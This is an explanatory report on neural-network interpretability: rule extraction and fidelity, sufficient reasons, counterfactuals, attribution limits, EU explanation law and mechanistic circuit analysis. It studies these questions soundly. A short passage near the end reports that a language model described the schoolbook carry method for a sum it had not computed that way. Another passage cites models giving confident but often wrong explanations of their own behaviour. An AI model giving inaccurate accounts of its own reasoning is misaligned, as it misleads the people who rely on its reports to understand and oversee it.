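The first variable raised fidelity by 23 percentage points, the second by 4.4, and the next fourteen by 7.7 together. Fidelity also varied widely by task, and with 16 variables it was 98.3% for spam but only 75.0% for sarcasm. Gao and colleagues also tried logical rules with at most five conditions, which reached 98.0% for spam and 69.3% for sarcasm.

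Rules based on 16 words that appeared in the text averaged only 71.7%. The internal variables do better because they usually respond to something other than the word they are named after, which was present for only about 10% of their activations. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", "soooo" turned on the variable "amazing". A reader can check the arithmetic of such a rule, but needs the network to get the values of its variables. This is a milder form of the problem with the invented word "blick", since names like "bad" at least suggest what kind of text to expect.

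The variables appear to reflect what the model uses. When Gao and colleagues deleted the words that activated the most heavily weighted variable in each text, the model's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of words at random.

Rules for graph networks, which classify items using the links between them, have a similar weakness. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) presents a method for extracting such rules and tests it on collections of scientific papers linked by citations. For each paper in a collection, the method first finds a set of word occurrences, in that paper or its neighbours, that is enough to fix the network's answer. It then fits a decision tree to these sets. On the Cora collection, 77 rules reached a fidelity of 90.7%,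 compared with 78.6% for 318 rules from an earlier method. Fidelity was 83.5% with 72 rules on Citeseer and 99.9% with 31 rules on PubMed.

These figures need some caution. A typical condition is that a certain word, in a paper one link away, belongs to the set that determined the answer. Checking this requires running the network, and because the program chooses the set once it has the answer, the conditions may reveal that answer. The network was also unusually simple, computing weighted sums with no ReLUs between layers.

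Researchers have tested these recent methods on made-up numbers, medical tables, citation networks and text. Trieu and Son leave image networks to future work, so the results provide little evidence about extracting rules from a network that recognizes faces.

### What a high fidelity can hide

Suppose a one-line rule is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. A network gives the same answer as the rule for 950 patients and corrects the rule's mistakes for the other 50, which raises the number of correct answers to 950. As a surrogate for the network, the rule has a fidelity of 95%, but it leaves out everything that made the network more accurate than the rule.

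A simple model can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes worse than a simple model fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, found this with medical insurance costs. Each model was scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a weighted sum fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. A second weighted sum, fitted to the network's predictions, scored 0.92 at matching those predictions but only 0.67 on the actual costs. Someone trying to understand how to predict insurance costs would have done better to use the first weighted sum. The study covers only weighted sums that predict numbers, but the same can happen with rules.

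Fidelity can also be lower for the decisions that most need explaining. In the J-Miner experiments, the 16-variable rules matched 88.8% of all the classifiers' answers, but only 66.2% of the 281 answers that were wrong. Someone who asks for an explanation of a classifier's mistake is therefore more likely to get a rule that would have given a different answer.

A surrogate can also match a network's answers because its inputs contain information about those answers. Gao and colleagues trained a small text-reading network to estimate the 16 variables, so that their rules could run without the original classifier. Its estimates were often wrong, but the rules matched the classifier more often with these estimates (91.1%) than with the true values (88.8%). When they trained another version to predict the classifier's answers as well, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the estimates became less accurate.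 Most of the changes in the rule's score moved it towards the classifier's answer, so the text-reading network was encoding that answer in variables that were supposed to describe the evidence.

High fidelity does not guarantee that people will understand the rules. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rules in ordinary words from language models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. One explanation labels a question about preparing fish as harmful because it mentions cutting off heads, despite the culinary context. Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98%, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

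The researchers then gave such rules to some colleagues and asked them to predict a model's decisions on ten prompts. The colleagues were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for a group who saw rules from an older method and 50% for tossing a coin. The study had only 18 people, so it is weak evidence about which rules are better. But neither group learned to predict the model well. Fidelity does not measure how well people can use the rules, because a computer calculates it by applying the rules itself.

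### Checking that a rule always holds

Researchers usually measure fidelity on a sample of inputs, so a rule that passes could still fail on some rare input. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Someone who knows the right activation pattern, and which of the rule's conditions hold, can always show that a false rule fails by solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer does quickly. No known method can always confirm a true rule quickly, because there may be far too many activation patterns to check.

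The proof starts from a logic puzzle with many on-off switches. Each clue lists three switch settings, at least one of which must be right. Wurm shows how to turn any such puzzle into a ReLU network that can output 1 if some combination of settings satisfies every clue, and otherwise always outputs less than 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would also solve all these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

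This is a worst-case result, and a computer can still check rules for many small networks. M-of-N rules and rules about weighted sums are equally hard to check in the worst case, so these more compact forms do not remove the difficulty.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of such rules can determine a network's numerical output exactly, unless the output is always the same. These rules only limit the output to certain values, such as "between 2 and 3", so if the output varies, someone can alter the network slightly in a small region without breaking any of them. Rules that end in a formula, like those for linear regions, avoid this problem because they give the exact output for each input. A yes-or-no answer can also have a complete set of rules, as XOR does.

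### Networks made of ANDs and ORs

Extraction is unnecessary if the network is already a set of rules. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) replace the usual hidden units with units that compute a logical AND and connect them to an output that computes OR. Each weight going into an AND unit lies between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the estimated probability that a condition must be true, and the size of a negative weight is the estimated probability that it must be false.

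Gradient descent can adjust these weights gradually. The program then rounds them to −1, 0 or 1, one at a time, keeping whichever value gives the smaller error on the training data. Suppose one unit has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". After rounding to 1, −1 and 0, the unit means "a ball that is not green". Finally, the program removes conditions and rules that do not help.

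Perreault and colleagues compared their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which also learns ANDs and ORs but combines them in a final weighted sum. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are high only when a model finds most of the target cases and raises few false alarms.

| Task | F1, logic network | Rules | F1, RRL | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has X won at noughts and crosses? | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
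| Chronic kidney disease | 98.1 | 7 | 98.9 | 35 |
| High or low income | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |
| Which way a balance tips | 57.5 | 94 | 73.9 | 692 |

In noughts and crosses, the logic network found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL also classified every board correctly, but its decisions depended on hundreds of small rules and their weights. For kidney disease, the researchers merged the networks from several training runs and found four rules that classified all 400 patients correctly. One rule predicts the disease in anyone with diabetes, which cannot be true in general. Perreault and colleagues warn that such a small dataset does not prove that the rules are exact.

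The logic network did much worse on income, even though its rules had about 23 conditions each. This is partly because logic networks are hard to train, since gradients tend to shrink as they pass through ANDs and ORs. Training also involves chance, so two runs can produce different rules that predict equally well.

The balance is difficult for another reason. It tips towards the side where weight multiplied by distance from the centre is greater. This one rule covers every case, but the logic network can only combine separate conditions on each weight and distance, so it would have to encode all 625 cases to get every one right.

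## Giving the reason for a single decision

Someone whose loan application fails wants the reason for that one refusal. Rules extracted from the bank's whole model may be too long to read, or may give the wrong answer in that person's case. Researchers have therefore defined explanations that cover only one decision. For a model f and an input x, the main kinds are:

- A sufficient reason is a set of x's feature values that fixes the answer whatever the other features are, with none to spare. Formally, f(z) = f(x) for every input z that shares those values, and no smaller part of the set has this property.
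- A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to x that changes the answer. Formally, it is an input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) that lies as close to x as possible.
- An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. In two of the most common methods, the scores add up to f(x) minus an average or reference output.

### Four tests on an orchid

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a small tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. The tree first tests whether the plant has fragrant flowers (x1). Its other tests are whether the plant has one or two leaves (x2), has large flowers (x3) and is sympodial (x4), meaning that it spreads sideways by new shoots.

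- If the flowers are fragrant, the tree goes on to test the other three features, but its answer depends only on whether the plant is sympodial.
- If they are not fragrant, it answers "Cattleya" only if the plant has all three of the other features.

A plant with all four features passes four tests to reach the answer "Cattleya", so the rule for its path has four conditions. Some of them are unnecessary, since the plant has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. A fragrant, sympodial plant is a Cattleya whatever its leaves and flower size, and a sympodial plant with large flowers and one or two leaves is a Cattleya whether or not it is fragrant.

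Three changes would flip the answer, and none of them contains another:

- make the plant non-sympodial
- remove the fragrance and change the number of leaves
- remove the fragrance and make the flowers small

The smallest change on the list alters only x4. Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every change on the list, because changing only features outside the reason could not alter the answer.

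Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) describe a simple way to find a sufficient reason in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*. The method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining ones no longer determine the answer. It stops when no more can be removed. The reason it finds depends on the order in which it tries the features. For the orchid, dropping fragrance first leads to {x2, x3, x4}, while dropping the leaves and then the flower size leads to {x1, x4}.

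A feature can also appear in a sufficient reason without being necessary for the decision. Fragrance is part of {x1, x4}, but the plant would still count as a Cattleya without it. To find out whether the decision depended on a feature, we have to check whether every sufficient reason contains it, or change the feature and run the model again.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, apply this check to an example of college admission. Luna is a repeat applicant from a rich hometown, with good grades, some work experience and a pass in the entrance exam. The classifier admits her, and there are four sufficient reasons:

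- exam, good grades, rich hometown
- exam, work experience, rich hometown
- exam, earlier application, rich hometown
- good grades, work experience, rich hometown

All four reasons include Luna's hometown, so the classifier would have rejected her if she had come from a poorer place. Someone who saw only one of these reasons could not tell that the hometown was necessary and the exam was not.

### 482 billion reasons for one digit

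Audemard and colleagues also trained ordinary decision trees on images of handwritten digits. The classification of one image had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, which would take more than 15,000 years to read at one per second.

The trees that separated 4s from 9s were not especially large, with about 540 nodes on average, and were right 95% of the time. A typical sufficient reason for one of their answers had 22 conditions, which someone could read in a minute. But a typical image had about 7.4 million such reasons, because many different combinations of pixels were enough to determine the answer. On the COMPAS data about re-arrest, which has far fewer features, the typical case had 16 reasons and the maximum was 444.

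A decision often has more than one sufficient reason, even when the model is a decision tree that anyone can inspect. The sufficient reasons for classifying a single image can have little in common. Whoever gives the explanation has to choose one, and a true reason can still mislead. For example, a bank could give a reason that mentions income and savings, and leave out all those that mention the applicant's postcode.

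One remedy is to summarize the whole set of reasons. Another digit image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, but six conditions appeared in all of them and only 94 appeared in at least one. For a tree, a computer can find both groups quickly without listing the reasons. It can often also calculate the share of reasons that include each condition. For the orchid, that share is 100% for x4 and 50% for each of the others.

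There are far fewer changes that flip the answer. A typical image of a 4 or a 9 had 61 of them, and a typical change altered only two conditions. These explanations are short, but someone looking at the altered image would probably still see the same digit. They show more about how easily the tree changes its answer than about what makes an image a 4.

Another remedy is to relax the guarantee. A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the remaining pixels, the vast majority of which don't look like a digit. Arenas and colleagues study reasons that only need to hold with a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. For the orchid, fixing x4 alone gives the answer "Cattleya" 62.5% of the time, because half of all sympodial plants are fragrant and a quarter of the rest have both of the other features. Adding large flowers raises this to 75%.

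These looser reasons can be shorter, but they are harder to find. A search that drops one feature at a time can get stuck, because removing a single feature may lower the probability of the same decision while removing several together restores it. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method finds such reasons quickly for every decision tree, though general-purpose logic solvers worked in practical cases.

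### Which change is the smallest?

For on-or-off features, we can measure a change by how many features it flips. For quantities such as income, somebody has to choose a measure of distance. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the formula that Wachter and colleagues introduced in 2017. It looks for the input x′ that minimizes

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wanted and d is the distance from the original input. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes large changes. Increasing λ forces the search closer to the desired output.

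Suppose a bank gives one point for every €1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and approves loans at 60 points. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and two years in the job has 50 points. Either €10,000 more income or two more years would be enough. If the distance measure treats €1,000 as equivalent to one year, the two extra years are the smaller change. If it treats €10,000 as equivalent to one year, the extra income is smaller. The applicant's advice therefore depends on the distance measure, even though the bank's model is the same.

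Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger, and REASONX lets users rule these out by adding conditions. It can also return a range of values when some features are left unspecified. In one example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater. For a room at −10°C, REASONX can return the result that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A range is more useful than a single example of a change because it shows how far the value can move before the prediction changes.

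### What a computer can find quickly

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how much computation it takes to answer such questions about different models with on-or-off features. In the table, "single-layer network" means one weighted sum with a threshold, which cannot compute XOR.

| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Network with hidden layers |
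|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Do these feature values fix the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known method always avoids exponential growth, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problem marked "harder still" would probably stay hard even for a machine that could instantly solve puzzles like the one in Wurm's proof about checking rules.

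The network with hidden layers does worst or joint worst on every question. Neither of the simpler models, the weighted sum and the tree, is best on all of them. Suppose a weighted sum has three features that are all on, weights of 5, 3 and 1, and a threshold of 7. The total is 9, so the answer is yes. Switching off the feature with the largest weight is enough to flip the answer, and keeping the two features with the largest weights on is enough to guarantee it. A computer only has to sort the weights to find these features. A tree has no such ranking, so finding the smallest set of features that guarantees its answer can require trying many combinations. But counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easy for a tree, because the computer can add up the counts from its branches.

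Under standard assumptions, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a particular network's decisions may still be easy to explain. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard for trees in general, but Audemard and colleagues' program typically found all the shortest ones within a second on most of their 90 datasets.

Even if a computer needs years to find the reason for a decision, a person may be able to understand it at a glance, for example if three features settle the decision. The table is therefore relevant to the claim that networks are hard to interpret, but it does not show that short explanations don't exist. Barceló and colleagues also accept that computing time is not the definitive measure of what people can understand.

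### How far solvers get with image networks

For image networks, researchers usually ask a narrower question about which pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the network's answer when all the others can change slightly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines sufficient explanations this way. The guarantee covers only images close to the original.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) starts from a standard procedure that goes through an image's pixels one by one.

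1. Let the next pixel vary, together with all the pixels released so far, and ask a solver whether the network's answer can change.
2. If the solver proves that it cannot, release the pixel.
3. If the solver finds an altered image with a different answer, keep the pixel fixed.
4. If the solver runs out of time, keep the pixel fixed as well.

They tested this on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained to resist small changes. For handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The procedure took about four hours per digit image and over seven hours for a small colour photograph. The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The solver never found a change that flipped the answer, so every pixel in these explanations was included because the solver had stopped without determining whether such a change existed.

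The researchers' improved method also lets the undecided pixels vary and keeps them in a separate group. For digits, it took 74 minutes per image. On average, it found actual changes of answer for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. For one digit, the pixels with actual changes suggested a way to turn it into a different digit, which a person can understand. These averages come from only three images of each type.

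*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by releasing many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately would not justify this, because two pixels can each be unnecessary and still matter together. Similarly, the orchid still counts as a Cattleya if it loses its fragrance or if its leaves change, but not if both happen.

Their program therefore calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the network towards another answer. Suppose the current answer leads by 10 points and the limits for four pixels are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The program can safely leave the first three out of the explanation, because their limits add up to 6, but not all four, because the total would be 12. Since the limits may overestimate the pixels' effects, the explanation is guaranteed to be sufficient but may include pixels that are not needed. The method produced explanations for a ResNet,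 a common type of image network, on small colour photographs, where exact methods were impractical.

### How attribution loses an interaction

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. We calculate them by revealing the input's features one at a time and recording how much each one changes the expected output. We then average each feature's changes over every possible order.

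The XOR network outputs 1 when the first switch is on and the second is off. We assume each switch is on half the time.

1. Before we know either switch, the expected output is 0.5.
2. Learning that the first is on leaves it at 0.5, because the second could still be on or off. The first switch gets 0.
3. Learning that the second is off raises it to 1. The second switch gets 0.5.
4. In the opposite order, the second switch gets 0 and the first gets 0.5.
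5. Averaging the two orders gives each switch a score of 0.25.

A model with no interaction between its inputs, whose output is 0.5 + 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, also has an average output of 0.5 and an output of 1 for this input. Turning the first switch on raises the average by 0.25, and turning the second off raises it by another 0.25, so the Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.25.

| x1 | x2 | XOR | Model with no interaction |
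|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two models have the same attribution for this input but disagree on the other three. Flipping both switches leaves the XOR output at 1 but changes the other model's output to 0. The scores don't show this difference because the calculation splits the switches' joint effect evenly between them.

Scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can work. For XOR, the pair of switches could be given the whole 0.5. Choosing the groups is difficult because 20 features have more than a million possible combinations.

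### Scores that do not answer "what if?"

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive score for income does not always mean that a higher income would help, though people often read it that way. Suppose a model uses only income, and its output is 0.6 for one applicant and 0.5 on average. The scores must add up to the difference, so income gets 0.1, whether the output would rise or fall if this applicant earned slightly more. If the model gave higher outputs to much richer applicants and the average rose to 0.7, the score would become −0.1, even though the outputs for this applicant and others with similar incomes had not changed.

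Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some chosen set of comparison inputs. A method is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

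Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a feature will raise the output. The theorem limits how reliable any such procedure can be:

chance of being right in the worst "yes" case + chance of being right in the worst "no" case ≤ 1

A procedure that is right at least 80% of the time for every model where the answer is yes must be wrong at least 80% of the time for some model where the answer is no. Its worst-case rates of being right in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away to give the score any desired value.

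The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the class of models is flexible enough to allow those alterations. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but single weighted sums are not, and the scores are reliable for them. The theorem is also another worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem occurs in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the input, did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

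Changing a feature and running the model again shows directly how that change affects the output, though it takes more computing time. Attributions describe how an output differs from the average, but it is a mistake to use them as advice about what to change.

### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation should at least make the model easier to predict. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input, with or without an explanation, and predict the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they try to change a feature so that the model gives a different answer.

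*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, as a minimal requirement. It uses a task where knowledge of the subject doesn't help, because people could otherwise predict an accurate model's output by working out the right answer themselves. The paper also cautions that people who can predict a model's output do not necessarily make better decisions with it.

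Studies with people have had mixed results. CW-Net's concepts helped people predict what a car would do, but the rules that Gajcin and colleagues extracted from language models did not let readers predict those models' behavior well.

Some recent studies test explanations on AI models instead of people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) changed important features of inputs to a forecasting model and asked a judge, apparently a language model, whether the forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. The judge was right 53% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 58% when it also had a written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The forecast rose in 28 of the 60 test cases, so always answering "higher" would have been right about 47% of the time. The judge was about equally confident with and without the written explanation.

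*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five other models of varying strength read a transcript, with or without the explanation, and predicted how the first model would respond to altered versions of the prompt. The original explanations did not improve the predictions. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

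These results are only indirect evidence about human readers, but they show that an explanation can sound informative without making the model easier to predict.

Being able to predict a model's decisions is not enough to correct it. Doctors could redraw the asthma graph in Caruana's pneumonia model because the graph was part of the model. An attribution or sufficient reason is calculated from a network, so editing it does not change the network. Engineers may notice a problem from it, but they still have to retrain the network or override it with a written rule.

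### What the law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was hard to understand because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do to comply.

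The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must allow her to challenge the decision. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

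Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the court did not consider this a concise and intelligible explanation. For example, the exact rule for one decision by the small digit network described earlier contains about 83,000 numbers. Such a rule is accurate, but a customer could not use it to challenge a decision.

The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives the customer something she can check. But one counterfactual is unlikely to satisfy the whole duty. For the orchid, "it would not be a Cattleya if it were not sympodial" is true but mentions only one of the four features the tree used. Similarly, CK might learn that a different address would have got her the contract, without learning what other data the company used or whether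 they were correct.

A better answer would list the data used and give several counterfactuals that involve different features. An explanation based on a surrogate would be riskier, because the company did not use the surrogate to make the decision.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, notes that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

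It is unclear whether a rejected borrower can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The Act's general starting date did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems will not apply to systems such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so it formally applies already. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them the right may have little practical effect.

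In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to know the lender's specific reasons. A reason such as "insufficient income" identifies a feature that counted against the applicant, much as an attribution does, but the applicant cannot tell from it how much more income would have been enough.

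## Reading the computation inside the network

A rejected borrower can learn from a counterfactual how the decision depends on the application, but not what steps the network took to reach it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those steps. They begin with features inside the network, such as a unit that responds to curved lines. They then follow the weights between features to find a circuit, a small part of the network that performs an identifiable part of the computation. Finally, they change or remove parts of the circuit and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

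We can try this on the small XOR network. Its unit h2 detects when both switches are on and cancels the count made by h1. To test this explanation, we can hold h2 at zero. The output when both switches are on then rises from 0 to 2, and the other three outputs stay the same, as they should if the explanation is right.

There are more ways to misread a larger network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that a network can contain information it never uses. The chest X-ray network whose hidden layers carried information about race may be an example. If removing a part changes the output, that shows the part matters, but not what it does. Other parts may also compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

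### Curve detectors written by hand

Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied ten units in InceptionV1, the image network called GoogLeNet earlier in this report. Each unit responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Earlier layers detect short straight lines, and a curve unit has positive weights where those lines would follow its arc and negative weights where they would cross it. The units' weights are roughly rotated copies of one another, so one description covers them all.

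*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this account by using it to set the weights by hand and putting the resulting detectors into the network. They responded to curves much as the trained ones did. The test is demanding because a mistaken account would have produced units that respond to the wrong things. But it covers only ten units, and people already had a word for what they detect. Having curve detectors also doesn't make a network rely on overall shape, since GoogLeNet followed texture more often than shape when the two conflicted.

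### Addition on a clock

If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums of this kind, with 113 hours on the clock instead of 12, and then worked out how it did them. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles, as IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, explains in a summary of later work. If w is the angle of one hour, the rule is ordinary trigonometry:

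cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Three o'clock is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. For their sum, the formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which belong to 30 degrees, or one o'clock. Subtracting 12 is unnecessary because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

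The network then scores every possible answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, but the hours on either side of it score 0.87, only 0.13 lower. The network therefore uses several hands that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. With a second hand that moves 150 degrees per hour, the right answer on the 12-hour clock scores 2 and the next-highest answer scores 1, so the gap grows from 0.13 to 1.

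Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's weights, at a handful of speeds. Removing those speeds ruined the network's answers, and removing everything else improved them. This explanation is about as complete as any we have of a trained network. Like the explanation of parity, it depends on having the right terms. A list of all the sums would have 12,769 lines, but a reader who thinks in terms of angles needs only the formulas above.

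Some other networks learn to do the same sums by averaging the positions of the two numbers on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the same direction from the centre as the midpoint between 11 and 2, and the midpoint between 8 and 5 lies on the same line on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 o'clock, so the line gives the answer. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method a network was using.

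### How a language model does sums

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its training is not limited to arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. This model receives any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol rather than as separate digits that it could add in columns.

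The researchers located the circuit by swapping parts of two calculations.

1. Give the model a sum such as "21 + 17 =" and store the values that each part of the network produces.
2. Give it another sum that it gets right, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one part with the stored values.
3. Measure how far the swap lowers the probability of 158 and raises that of 38.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the results over many sums.

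A few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, brought the numbers and the operator together at the end of the sum. Layers of ordinary units in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced each part outside this circuit with its average value, the model still gave the right answers 96% as much support as the full model did. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to get the sums right.

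They then plotted how strongly each important unit responded to every pair of numbers. One unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No unit can do a subtraction alone, but if one supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports those from 155 to 165, and a third supports those that end in 8, only 158 gets support from all three.

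Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It is more like MYCIN than like the clock, because many weak rules each add a little evidence. When the researchers switched off all the units for one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer, as one would expect if several kinds of rule support each answer.

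The explanation is less complete than the percentages make it sound. The 96% comes from sums that the model had answered correctly. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to a rule, but a match required only about 60% overlap between the sums that activated the unit most and those the rule covers. The explanation also says little about why the model makes mistakes. Sums that the model got wrong had more matching units on average than sums it got right, and the units' support for the right answer was only slightly weaker.

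In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the total, while another computed that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was not how it had computed the answer. Language models learn from texts in which people explain sums this way, so they can easily give that explanation without using the method.

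The Anthropic researchers traced the sum through a more readable imitation of the model's layers, so they also had to test their findings on the original model. Such surrogates can leave things out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists incompleteness among the field's open problems and false confidence from partial understanding among its risks.

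### Units that respond to several things

The curve units were easy to name because each responds to one kind of thing, but many units respond to more than one. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 307,000 units, and a later model wrote a short description of what each one responded to. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in only 5,203 units.

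The usual explanation is called superposition. A network may need more features than it has units, so it represents each feature as a combination of units. Suppose it has to store three features in two numbers. The two numbers can be treated as coordinates on a plane, with each feature given its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because if two are present at once, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Either number on its own responds to a mixture of features.

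Researchers try to undo such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the values of the first network's units. It turns those values into a much longer list of features, then rebuilds the original values from the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features on at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* presented the method as a way to find the directions that superposition would hide. By mid-2024, researchers were applying it to models with billions of weights.

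The features are often easier to name than units, but they depend on the autoencoder as well as the network being studied. Barez and colleagues describe features that never switch on, duplicates, and features that change when the autoencoder's training starts from different random numbers. Hu and colleagues note that there is no unique way to break a network's activity into such features. A feature with a clear name may therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the network.

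### Were the units readable all along?

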